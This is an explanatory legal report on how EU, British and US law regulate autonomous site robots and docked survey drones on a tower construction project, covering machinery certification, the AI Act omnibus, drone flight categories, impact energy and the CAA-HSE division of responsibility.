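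The regulation also covers the machine's psychological effects. Belzile and colleagues scored startling a worker higher than hitting one in their Montreal assessment, and Annex III now requires makers to adapt protection against contact and psychological stress to people and machines sharing a space. Where relevant, a machine designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must also communicate what it is going to do and why. This requirement covers only communication to "operators", meaning people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. An electrician who passes the robot in a corridor is not an operator, so the site induction will have to provide the explanation.

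### Safety functions that learn

Part A of Annex I includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only those systems. The list is short partly because a category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess its risks. Learning safety functions arguably meet both of those further conditions.

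The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the maker intended. The control system of such a machine must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could be hazardous. Someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

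These rules are demanding, but the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which machines they cover. Suppose a maker trains a vision system on millions of images, freezes it before sale and never lets it learn on site. The maker could argue that the system no longer evolves and so doesn't need a notified body. A safety inspector could reply that a frozen system is just as hard to predict when it meets something new, and that this unpredictability was the reason for requiring outside assessment. Industry associations evidently thought the point was unsettled, because, according to ETUC, they asked for outside assessment to wait until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide had dealt with the subject.

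The machine must be able to show, in an easily accessible form, which safety-relevant software it is running, so the principal contractor's engineer can check the version before sending the robot out. The control system must also keep a record of each new version of the safety software for five years, but only for authorities checking compliance. These requirements make software updates easier to trace and partly fill the gap that PUWER leaves over them.

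Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, whether physical or digital, takes on the duties of a manufacturer. A change counts only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A planned overnight update therefore doesn't count, even if the robot passes closer to people the next morning, and the maker remains responsible for it through its original risk assessment.

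### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include any system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if a law listed in Annex I of the Act requires third-party assessment of the product. For products in Section A of the annex, such as toys and lifts, the AI requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU has to bring the requirements in through the sector's own law.

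Machinery used to be the first entry in Section A. The Commission's plan for simplifying the Act did not touch machinery law: the version that Parliament amended in March 2026, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), has only the AI Act and the aviation regulation in its title. By the time Parliament and the Council signed the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July, the title included the Machinery Regulation as well. The act became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and has been in force since 27 July. It moves machinery in four steps:

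1. It deletes the machinery entry from Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B, as point 21.
2. It limits what applies to high-risk AI in Section B products. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws, remain. The Act's provisions on regulatory sandboxes apply only once the sector's law includes the high-risk requirements.
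3. It requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within two months, or four if either of them extends the period. The new requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028.
4. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, makers can use those written for the AI Act and still benefit from the presumption of conformity.

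The European Union also requires the delegated acts to cover the AI Act's main technical requirements, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They must cover quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents as well. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
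| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must have specified where other Section A product laws can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for the uses in Annex III to the AI Act, some of which involve managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for Section A products; equivalent machinery requirements are due |

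The aviation change is much smaller. Aviation law was already in Section B, and the 2024 Act had told the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when making certain aviation rules, including those for drones. The Omnibus extends that instruction to seven more articles, on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The EU describes this as a technical correction. The instruction has no deadline, and it is weaker than the one for machinery because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account.

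The survey firm's drone gains nothing new from the Omnibus, because the Machinery Regulation excludes aeronautical products to the extent that aviation law covers the relevant safety requirements. The dock on the roof, however, probably counts as machinery, because it never flies and its motorised lid could trap a hand.

### Relief from duplication, or a gap?

Makers of site robots have good reason to welcome the move, because they can work from one law, with one set of essential requirements and one kind of assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French body on occupational risks, describes the regulation as the primary framework for AI systems that perform a safety function in a machine. This addresses much of Perlo and colleagues' complaint about tangled requirements.

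The Omnibus may have had less duplication to remove than this suggests, because the AI Act already let makers fold its requirements into the product's existing conformity assessment. The Omnibus's recitals describe the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, but five recitals later they justify the machinery move by a risk of overlaps.

No law yet makes the high-risk AI requirements binding on machinery. A maker whose robot uses machine learning to detect people does not currently have to meet the AI Act's standard for training data or report serious incidents under the Act. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them by a year for every product in Annex I, including toys and lifts. If the Commission acts on time, the move to Section B will not delay them further for machinery.

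On 2 August 2028 the AI Act's requirements will begin to apply automatically to toys and lifts. For machinery they depend on a delegated act that the Commission must draft and that Parliament or the Council can reject, and the Omnibus provides no fallback if the act is late or rejected. The move also has a permanent effect, because the list of what the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. General EU workplace law still requires employers to inform and consult workers, though in less specific terms.

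The gap in the meantime is only partial. From January 2027 a robot with a self-evolving safety function will need a notified body, a defined task and movement space, and a year of decision records. Makers must correct, withdraw or recall machines that don't comply, and tell the authorities immediately if one presents a risk. Annex III has no explicit standard for the quality of training data, which matters a great deal for a detector that may have been trained on thousands of warehouse workers and very few people kneeling behind a stack of plasterboard. The definition of "self-evolving" matters more than the timetable, because if a frozen detector doesn't need a notified body, it generally won't be high-risk under the AI Act either, and the Commission's new requirements won't apply to it.

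### British rules and American standards

In England, the tower's robot falls under the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which Britain made to implement the 2006 directive and kept after leaving the EU. They have the same basic structure as the EU rules, with essential requirements, a technical file, a declaration and a mark. They have no category for autonomous mobile machinery, so a robot's maker must apply rules about drivers to a driverless machine. They also don't mention self-evolving safety functions, and the AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. Ministers can choose to accept machines certified under the EU's new text, because the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives them power to recognise EU requirements.

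Two older British duties partly make up for this. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act requires designers, makers, importers and suppliers of equipment for use at work to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe, and to do any necessary testing. "Supply" includes leasing, so the robot's supplier owes this duty. PUWER also requires the employer to ensure that equipment met the design laws that applied when it first went on the market. The principal contractor can't assume that the mark is genuine or that the paperwork describes the robot it received.

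In the United States, nobody has to certify a workplace robot to a federal agency before selling it, and OSHA has no standard specific to robots. Makers rely mainly on consensus standards, which committees of manufacturers, users and safety specialists negotiate. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. One part covers robot makers and the other covers the firms that install the robots. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, publishes the American version as R15.06-2025.

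These standards are voluntary, but buyers can write them into contracts, and OSHA can cite them as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. An EU maker must have its proof ready before the sale, while an American maker may not have to produce any unless a customer asks or someone gets hurt.

### Factory standards on a building site

The standards committees mostly had factories and warehouses in mind. ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms, defined as reprogrammable manipulators with at least three axes. The 2025 revision absorbed earlier guidance on people working beside robots, including limits on contact force, so the standard no longer assumes that every arm is fenced off. But it still assumes that an installer designs the workspace around a known task. Nobody on the tower has that job, and the workspace changes every week. The standard doesn't cover the wheeled scanner, which has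 no arm, but it could apply to a bricklaying robot.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, comes closer. Its tests for detecting people use two cylinders, one 200 mm across and 600 mm long that lies on the floor like a fallen person, and one 70 mm across and 400 mm tall that stands upright like a leg. A truck that stops for both should stop for most people in a warehouse aisle. On the tower it might also meet a painter on a stepladder with thin legs, and passing both tests would be weak evidence that it would stop in time. The standard also relies on prepared routes with enough clearance for people to get out of the way, and on marked hazard zones where there isn't enough, but few corridors on the tower would stay clear for long.

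Even the standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, ISO 17757, relies on zones with controlled access. Such zones suit a quarry, or a large groundworks site before other trades arrive, but would be hard to maintain on an occupied floor.

Makers of legged robots have even less guidance. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports a review of five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged mobile robots, none of which had been published when the review was written. The main technical difficulty is stopping safely. A wheeled robot usually stands still when its power is cut, but a legged robot may collapse, possibly down a staircase with someone below it. As with the drone, an emergency stop button that only cuts the motors could increase the danger.

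The presumption of conformity is much less useful to the maker of a construction robot because there is no suitable standard. The maker can rely on general standards for brakes or electrical safety, but it has to justify from first principles the way the robot detects people on an unfinished floor. Some makers will be tempted to avoid the problem by describing the intended use as "level, finished indoor floors". This would not fully protect them, because the law also covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, and a maker that supplies a firm leasing robots to builders can foresee their use on building sites. It would also leave the principal contractor in a weak position, because the contractor would be using the robot outside the conditions the maker had tested. Before signing the lease, the contractor should check that the instructions cover construction sites and ask which obstacles the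 maker used in its tests.

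## What does aviation law require of a drone at work?

A class mark shows that a drone met its product rules when it went on sale. Permission to fly it is separate and depends mostly on who is underneath and whether the pilot can see the drone. Both factors count against the tower's drone, because its route runs above a working site and beside a busy pavement, and its pilot is in an office across the city.

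### Three categories of flight

The EU sorts drone flights into three categories by risk, and Britain kept an amended version of the scheme after leaving the EU. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the transport minister Lord Hendy described "open" flights as low-risk, "specific" flights as riskier and "certified" flights as the riskiest.

| Category | Typical flight | Permission needed |
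|---|---|---|
| Open | Drone under 25 kg, in the pilot's sight, no higher than 120 m, at a distance from people that depends on the drone's class | None for the individual flight, though most users must register and pass a theory test |
| Specific | A flight that breaks one of the open limits | Usually an authorisation from the aviation authority, based on a risk assessment |
| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying a large drone over crowds | Certification of the aircraft and normally of the operator too |

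The tower's drone can't fly in the open category because its pilot can't see it. According to the Law Commission, flights beyond the pilot's line of sight are possible only in the specific and certified categories. Even if the pilot could see the drone from the pavement, its weight would be a problem. The open rules allow some drones of less than 4 kg to fly fairly close to people, but drones of 4 kg or more must stay at least 150 m from residential, commercial and industrial areas. The survey firm's drone weighs exactly 4 kg, so it would have to keep that distance.

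A lighter model with a European class mark would be acceptable for now, because British users can fly such a drone until the end of 2027 as if it had the equivalent UK mark, according to the Countryside Alliance's *Drone guidance*. Distance from people would still matter. Under the EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2020), the pilot of one class of light drone may fly close to people only if the pilot "reasonably expects that no uninvolved person will be overflown".

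The survey firm therefore needs an authorisation in the specific category. In Britain it would normally apply using the UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment (UK SORA), which the CAA introduced in April 2025. The firm first marks out the airspace the drone will use and adds a buffer on the ground in case it strays or falls. It then scores the ground risk based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. For a drone less than a metre across that flies no faster than 25 metres per second, the score is 1 if the firm controls everyone on the ground, and 6 over a district with 5,000 to 50,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute or similar precaution can lower the score. The firm also rates the chance of meeting another aircraft, and the two ratings determine how much evidence the CAA will want about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

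A common starting point is to make the buffer as wide as the drone is high, so a drone flying at 30 m needs about 30 m of ground beyond its flight area. On a city site, that includes the pavement on the street side, so the firm can't earn the lowest score just by clearing the site.

The air risk is easier to deal with because few crewed aircraft fly within metres of a tower block. The CAA has a policy for such "atypical" airspace, and the Law Commission expects that policy and UK SORA to simplify approval for low-risk flights beyond the pilot's sight. This is largely why the Commission saw no need to allow these flights in the open category.

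If the tower stood in Lyon, the firm would apply to the French aviation authority. Operators in the EU can instead declare that they will follow a published standard scenario, but the scenario for flights beyond the pilot's sight requires a sparsely populated area.

An authorised operator has continuing duties, which the CAA publishes as *UAS.SPEC.050 Responsibilities of the UAS operator*. The survey firm must name a remote pilot for each flight, train its staff, guard against unlawful interference and plan routes that limit noise. It must keep records of maintenance and unusual occurrences for three years. The drone needs a green flashing light and a device that broadcasts its identity, unless the CAA has waived that requirement.

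The firm's strictest duty is to use a drone designed so that a possible failure will not lead it to leave its planned airspace "or to cause a fatality". A 4 kg drone with nothing to slow its fall doesn't meet this duty above a crowded pavement, however good the pilot is. The firm has to keep people out from underneath or soften the landing.

Much of the popular guidance leaves out these duties. In *The Drone and Model Aircraft Code* (2026), the CAA tells readers they need its authorisation for more advanced flying. A site manager who reads only the Code will therefore miss most of the rules for a drone that flies from a dock.

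### Does a site briefing make a worker "involved"?

British and EU drone law gives special protection to uninvolved people. *Article 2 Definitions* defines people as uninvolved if they either are not participating in the flight or are unaware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A worker who knows the precautions is therefore still uninvolved unless they are also taking part in the flight.

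The CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions* counts people as participating if they are the drone's operator or act on the operator's behalf, such as the remote pilot and ground crew. A plasterer working for someone else is therefore uninvolved, even if they attended the induction, signed the sheet and know the flight times.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gets to much the same place by another route. In EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?*, an answer last updated in October 2020, a person needs to do the following to count as involved:

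- consent explicitly to being part of the operation, for example to the drone flying overhead
- receive instructions and precautions for an emergency
- be free of any activity that would stop them checking where the drone is and getting out of its way.

EASA adds that people cannot count as involved if their work prevents them from following the drone. It also rejects a notice printed on an event ticket as a way of getting consent, so a paragraph in an induction pack may not be enough either. EASA treats the driver of a car under a drone as uninvolved, partly because a nearby drone could distract the driver and cause a crash. A drone could distract an excavator operator on a building site in the same way.

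The same person could still pass one test and fail the other. A labourer who agrees to stop work, listens to the instructions and watches the drone until it lands would pass EASA's test. The CAA would also ask whether the labourer was acting for the survey firm.

Briefing workers doesn't change their status in aviation law. Construction law still requires a briefing, which lowers the risk by telling workers where not to be. Contractors might find the aviation rule too strict for a building site, where trained people work near hazards all day, but the usual practice for crane lifts is also to keep people out from under the load, because a briefing doesn't make it safe to stand there.

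The practical solution is a controlled ground area, which the regulation defines as an area where the operator can ensure that only involved people are present. The survey firm can't order other employers' workers off a scaffold, but the principal contractor can direct the contractors who employ them. The construction phase plan could schedule early flights and give the survey firm marshals to keep the ground below the route clear. The marshals would count as involved people once they act for the firm and know its precautions.

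In the specific category, the CAA may authorise a firm to fly a drone near uninvolved people if the firm shows that the risk is low enough. The firm must then keep to the authorisation's conditions on every flight, even when work is behind schedule.

### British offences since January 2026

The rules that took effect on 1 January 2026 changed what operators must do as well as how the courts can punish them. According to the *Explanatory Note*, open-category operators must now register any camera drone of 100 g or more, and the CAA will issue registration numbers only to adults. The CAA may also waive some requirements for flights in the specific category.

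In *Part two* of their guidance for construction firms, Croft and Rhodes (2026) explain that an operator commits an offence by causing or permitting a flight that breaks the rules. Failures in registration, pilot competence, operations manuals and record-keeping can also lead to penalties. Endangering an aircraft is much more serious and can lead to up to five years in prison.

A director, manager, secretary or similar officer can be convicted of one of the new offences along with the company only if prosecutors prove that the officer consented to it or connived in it, or that it happened through the officer's neglect. If the survey firm's operations director learns that a pilot's training has lapsed and lets the flights continue, that looks like connivance, or even consent. A director who was supposed to check the training records and never opened them would risk a finding of neglect.

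Anyone accused can avoid liability by proving that reasonable care could not have prevented the breach. A motor failure that came without warning might qualify, provided the firm can produce the maintenance records.

The principal contractor is neither the operator nor the pilot, so these offences are hard to apply to it. If its site manager pressed the survey firm to fly over an occupied scaffold, a prosecutor would have to rely on workplace law or on the general law about encouraging an offence.

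Few builders may know any of this. Lord Hendy told the Lords that the CAA was emailing about 500,000 registered drone operators, but a contractor that only hires drone firms isn't on that list. Lord Moylan, for the opposition, supported the regulations but warned ministers not to treat an email as the end of their responsibility. He also found it curious that the Lords debated the offences without the underlying rules in front of them, which ministers had made under a procedure that doesn't require a debate.

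### The United States and Part 107

Most commercial drones under 55 lb (25 kg) in the United States fly under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations. Section 107.31 requires the remote pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight with no aid other than glasses or contact lenses, so a video feed isn't enough. If the tower were in Texas, the survey firm would need a waiver, which the FAA grants only if it finds that the firm can fly safely under the waiver's terms.

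Section 107.39 prohibits flight over a human being, with three exceptions. The person may be directly participating in the operation, or may be under a covered structure or inside a stationary vehicle that gives reasonable protection. Otherwise the flight must fit one of four categories:

- **Category 1** covers drones of 0.55 lb (250 g) or less, with no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin.
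- **Category 2** covers drones that would injure a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of kinetic energy.
- **Category 3** uses the same test with a limit of 25 foot-pounds, and adds restrictions on where the drone may fly.
- **Category 4** covers drones with an FAA airworthiness certificate.

Drones in Categories 2 and 3 must also have no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin, and the maker or another applicant must declare to the FAA that the model complies.

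The FAA reads "directly participating" narrowly. It covers the pilot, observers and others whose help the flight needs to be safe, so an electrician doesn't become a participant by attending an induction. But an induction can still matter legally, because a Category 3 drone may fly over a closed or restricted-access site if everyone there is on notice that it may pass overhead. A fenced building site with a good induction could meet that condition, but the pavement outside could not, so a Category 3 drone could at most pass over people there without lingering.

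So an induction can help an American contractor comply with the law, but only if the drone meets the injury limit. In Britain or France, everyone who attended the same induction would still count as "uninvolved".

### What a falling drone carries

Ignoring air resistance, a 4 kg drone that falls 30 m lands at about 24 metres per second (54 miles an hour) with 4 × 9.81 × 30 ≈ 1,180 joules of kinetic energy. The American limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds are about 15 and 34 joules. The drone would reach the higher limit after falling less than a metre.

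The 1,180 joules are the energy the drone carries. That is 35 times the higher limit, but the limits refer to the energy that a rigid object transfers to the person it hits, which the FAA uses as a benchmark for how bad the injury would be. A drone isn't rigid, and it transfers only part of its energy. Some goes into breaking its own arms, and some stays with it as it glances off and keeps falling.

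Air resistance also reduces the drone's energy at impact. If its drag area (frontal area multiplied by drag coefficient) were 0.1 square metres, which is plausible for this size, it would land with roughly 770 joules of kinetic energy.

In 2017, before the FAA allowed routine flights over people, Campolettano, Bland and colleagues at Virginia Tech showed how much the difference matters. For *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, they dropped three DJI drones a total of 18 times from 5.5 m onto the head of a crash-test dummy. The energy figures below follow from each drone's mass and the height of the drop.

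| Drone | Energy carried | Peak head acceleration: median (middle half of results) | Estimated risk of serious neck injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom 3, 1.2 kg | 65 joules | 32 g (13–35 g) | Below 10% |
| Inspire 1, 3.1 kg | 167 joules | 62 g (50–70 g) | Appreciable |
| S1000+, 11 kg | 594 joules | 86 g (34–505 g) | Median of 70% |

The lightest drone carried almost twice the energy allowed by the higher American limit, yet the estimated risk of serious neck injury stayed below 10%. The heaviest drone was far more dangerous on average, but its results varied greatly. Much of the energy went into the dummy's head when the drone's body struck it squarely, but when an arm struck first, the arm broke off and the rest of the drone fell away.

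Campolettano and colleagues also flew drones into the dummy, with similar results. One Phantom 3 hit the dummy with a leg, which bent, and the head accelerated at only 7 g. Another hit it full in the face and produced 72 g. The S1000+, nine times as heavy, produced only 43 g in its one successful flight because an arm absorbed the impact and snapped. Part of a propeller blade lodged in the dummy's skin, which helps explain why the FAA has a separate rule about exposed rotating parts.

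Weight and height alone are therefore not enough to work out an injury, and a maker that wants to use Category 2 or 3 has to show by testing or analysis what its own drone does. The study is limited evidence about the tower because it involved few impacts, its injury formulas came from car crashes and American football, and 5.5 m is less than two storeys. Still, the Inspire 1's drop already produced a noticeable risk to the neck, which a hard hat protects less well than the skull. The survey firm's drone would carry about seven times as much energy.

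The calculation is most useful for choosing precautions. To land with no more than 34 joules of kinetic energy, a 4 kg drone would have to come down at about 4 metres per second. That requires a parachute, and a drone that fails 10 m above a scaffold may not have enough height for one to open. Keeping people off the ground below works at any height. If the drone injured a pedestrian in Britain, its owner would generally have to pay compensation even without proof of fault.

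### The proposed Part 108

Waivers are poorly suited to approving two routine flights a day. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would create a standing approval system for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Under the version it published in August 2025, a survey company could hold a permit for up to 25 active drones. The company would be mainly responsible for its flights, acting through an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, none of whom would need a pilot's certificate.

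The FAA's Part 108 rule was not final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the White House's regulatory review office had been considering the final text since 10 July. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to issue the rule. The FAA had already issued the proposal almost a year late.

The main dispute is about who gives way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft near airports and heliports or over the most densely populated areas, so a drone beside a city tower might still have to give way to a helicopter. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan also cites a later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, which found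 gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

Until a final rule takes effect, a firm planning a docked drone in the United States should budget for a waiver.

### One pilot, many drones, or none

The FAA proposes not to require a certified pilot for these flights. In Britain, the Law Commission's final report of May 2026 would keep the broad definition of a remote pilot, which becomes awkward as docks become more common. If the survey firm's employee watches ten building sites on ten screens, the employee is the pilot of all ten drones, with a pilot's duties for each.

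Outside the open category, no law specifically prohibits one person from flying several aircraft at once, but none clearly permits it either. The Commission recommends that the regulations state plainly that this is lawful when the CAA authorises it. It decided against a fixed maximum number of aircraft, preferring that the CAA set a number in each authorisation and publish guidance as it gains experience.

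That is reasonable while there is so little experience to go on, since ten drones on slow, repeated routes may demand less attention than two in changing weather. But two alarms can sound at once. A pilot who is sending one drone home can't also steer another away from a crane, and the law will still treat that pilot as responsible for both. The CAA can enforce the existing duty to provide controls that minimise pilot error and don't cause unreasonable fatigue, but it would be better for the authorisation to state what each drone must do when its pilot is busy with another.

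An autonomous operation has no pilot to carry these duties. The present rules tell the operator to allocate the pilot's tasks "properly" during an autonomous flight, but they don't identify who could perform them. The Commission thought it would be difficult to assign them to any particular person. It recommends requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can perform them itself. For autonomous flights in the specific category, the aircraft would have to be able to:

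1. comply with the limits and conditions in its authorisation
2. avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and end the flight if continuing might endanger other aircraft, people, animals, property or the environment
3. obey the limits on flying in restricted areas
4. follow the operator's procedures
5. stay away from emergency response work unless the emergency services have given permission.

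A person who can see the street can do the last of these easily. If a fire engine pulled up outside the flats opposite the tower, a pilot watching the video would land the drone. An autonomous drone would need to recognise the scene itself or receive a message quickly, and the fire service may have no way to send one. The survey firm would also have to trust the maker's evidence on all five points, because it could hardly test them all itself.

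This recommendation would make the operator's position clearer but also more exposed. The operator is already legally responsible for the pre-flight checks, though it can have staff or technology carry them out. For certified flights, such as those carrying passengers, the Commission thought the pilot's responsibilities should broadly move to the operator as well, but it found too much uncertainty to make a formal recommendation.

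It also recommends compulsory flight data recorders for autonomous drones, so that accident investigators can learn what happened. The recommendation doesn't cover the tower's current flights, because an employee can intervene. But the drone makes the same decisions whether or not someone can intervene, and an investigator would want the same data after a crash, so the survey firm should keep detailed logs even if it doesn't have to.

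None of this is law yet. The Government owed the Commission an interim response within six months of publication, by 20 November 2026, but there was no sign of one in early December. In Solicitors Journal's *Law Commission proposes changes for drone safety*, a CAA director welcomes the report and promises to consider the recommendations in full, but the CAA doesn't speak for ministers. The Commission doesn't expect autonomous flight in the medium term, so a delay matters more to firms that want one pilot to watch several sites than to firms that want autonomous drones.

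### Flying indoors

A drone inside a closed building can't hit an airliner, which removes the main reason for aviation law to apply. All three jurisdictions accept this to some extent, but Britain has recently narrowed its exemption.

Under EASA's guidance, the EU drone regulation doesn't apply to flights inside buildings or other closed spaces, such as tanks, silos and mines, where a drone is very unlikely to escape into the open air. The FAA also takes the view that its drone rules apply to outdoor airspace and not to flights inside a building. Both exclusions apply regardless of who else is present.

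The CAA used to take the same position. The March 2025 version of *Introduction to drone flying and the UK rules* said that flights within buildings, or in spaces such as a closed net, were not subject to aviation legislation. According to the *Explanatory Note* to the 2026 rules, the new Article 2A exempts a flight only if the area is wholly or mainly enclosed and no uninvolved person is present.

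On a building site, the condition about people is hard to meet. If the survey firm flew a small drone through the tower's stairwell while an electrician was working there, the electrician would count as uninvolved under the CAA's test and the exemption would not apply. The firm would then need to comply with the open category or obtain an authorisation, even though the drone could not leave the building. Ministers may not have had working building sites in mind, but the wording has this effect. The firm can avoid the problem by clearing the floor before the flight.

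The other half of the condition is also in doubt. Halfway through construction, the tower's upper floors have slabs and columns but no outer walls, so they are hardly "mainly enclosed", and a drone could drift out over the street. Lower down, where the cladding is on and only a few windows are missing, the exemption probably applies as long as the floor is empty.

Workplace safety law still covers an exempt flight, but the contractor has no authorisation to show what a regulator considered safe.

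## Where does the aviation regulator's authority stop and the workplace regulator's begin?

When the tower's drone flies outdoors, aviation law and workplace law both apply to the flight. British regulators have agreed how to divide responsibility for it. In the United States, the workplace safety statute removes OSHA's authority where another federal agency has already used its own.

### The British agreement

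The agreement is a memorandum of understanding between the CAA, HSE and HSENI, the workplace regulator for Northern Ireland. It is meant to stop them duplicating work or placing conflicting demands on firms. The details are in CAP 1484, guidance that the CAA (2017) published for staff of all three bodies. It divides the work as follows:

- HSE regulates the health and safety of all work on and around an aircraft on the ground, except what crew members do on board.
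- The CAA regulates the safety of aircraft and flying, including airworthiness, operators and pilots.
- The CAA also regulates the health and safety of crew members while they are on board.

The CAA's responsibility for crew comes from working time regulations made in 2004. According to the guidance, the CAA can issue improvement and prohibition notices like HSE's only in this part of its work. The tower's drone carries nobody, so the CAA can't use those notices against the survey firm, but it can suspend or vary the firm's authorisation, or prosecute. Only HSE could issue a notice to stop people working underneath the drone.

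A remote pilot is a crew member but never boards the aircraft, so ordinary workplace law covers the pilot's desk, screen and hours. The local council probably enforces that law, because councils rather than HSE cover most offices. One flight can therefore involve three enforcing bodies even if nothing goes wrong.

CAP 1484 barely mentions drones, which share one table row with model aircraft in a chapter on recreational flying and parachuting. In that row, the CAA is responsible for the operating rules and a permission for commercial flights, which Britain has since replaced with the three risk categories. HSE and local councils enforce health and safety law "in relation to work activities on the ground". The guidance's chapter on people whom a crashing aircraft might hit deals mainly with land at the ends of runways and with airport planning.

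Version 4.1 of the memorandum is dated October 2025 and carries a signature from June 2026. In it, the CAA (2026) and its partners name "remotely piloted aircraft" among the emerging technologies on which they will cooperate to enforce new regulations. They leave the detailed working arrangements to CAP 1484. The CAA still listed the first version of that document, from March 2017, as current in June 2026.

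Other official pages don't help a site manager either. HSE describes the memorandum as covering "public transport aircraft", which do not include camera drones. In July 2026 HSE's published list of agreements still gave the 2017 date for the CAA memorandum and had no separate entry for drones. The CAA's contacts schedule names a contact for each chapter of the guidance but none for drones, so a question about the tower's drone would presumably go to the unit for recreational flying.

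### When is a drone "in flight"?

Lawyers often summarise the British division by saying that the CAA regulates flight and HSE regulates everything else. The law firm Clyde & Co described it this way in *Flying High?* (2020), but warned that the line could blur as drones became more common at work. The summary works only if everyone agrees on when a flight starts and ends.

Article 3 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (2016) treats a "pilotless flying machine" as in flight from the moment it first moves for the purpose of taking off until it next comes to rest after landing. The tower's drone has a pilot, but the definition for piloted machines starts after the crew has embarked, so the pilotless definition fits better.

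Strictly, though, neither definition applies to the tower's drone. Article 23 exempts drones that don't need certification from all but a short list of the Order's articles, and article 3 is not on the list. CAA's *The 2020 amendment to the Air Navigation Order 2016* (2020) explains that drones subject to certification remain under the whole Order, so article 3 does apply to the largest and riskiest drones. For a 4 kg camera drone, the definition is a sensible guide, but a court wouldn't have to use it.

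Accident investigators use a different test. Under *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, an accident to an unmanned aircraft can happen from the time it is "ready to move with the purpose of flight" until it has come to rest and its main propulsion system has shut down. This period starts earlier and ends later than the article 3 period. It determines which events count as air accidents and does not affect whether HSE or the CAA enforces the law, but Clyde & Co use its wording to define flight.

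CAP 1484 generally divides the regulators' work by whether the aircraft is on the ground and who is at risk, and it uses neither test. A note on maintenance accidents also relies on a 1996 definition of "aircraft accident" that no drone could meet, because it requires people on board who intend to fly.

### One flight, minute by minute

Suppose the drone makes its afternoon flight at two o'clock, while scaffolders are working on the façade. The last column shows which regulator would probably lead if someone got hurt then.

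| Time | What happens | In flight under article 3? | Within the accident investigators' period? | Probable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | The battery charges in the closed dock | No | No | HSE |
| 13:58 | The lid opens and the drone checks its systems | No | Arguably, once it is ready to move | HSE |
| 14:00 | The motors start, but the drone stays on its pad | Probably not | Yes | **Unclear**, probably HSE |
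| 14:01 | The drone lifts off | Yes | Yes | CAA |
| 14:07 | It hovers above the scaffolders | Yes | Yes | **Unclear**, CAA for the flight and HSE for the work below |
| 14:15 | It lands and stands still with its rotors turning | No | Yes | **Unclear**, probably HSE |
| 14:16 | The rotors stop | No | No | HSE |
| 14:25 | A technician replaces a worn battery | No | No | HSE, with the CAA interested in the next flight |

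At 14:00 the rotors can already cut a roofer's hand, although the drone hasn't moved. The nearest comparison in CAP 1484 is pushback, when a tug moves an airliner away from its stand. During pushback, the CAA is responsible for the aircraft and its crew, and HSE for the ground staff around it. A roofer beside the dock is much like those ground staff, so HSE should lead even if the drone has begun to roll or rise slightly. The same question arises in the few seconds after landing.

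An interrupted flight is harder to classify. If the drone catches in the scaffold netting with its rotors still turning, it may have come to rest but it hasn't landed, so on a literal reading of article 3 it is still in flight. HSE would normally regulate a scaffolder's attempt to reach out and free it, while the CAA still regulates the drone.

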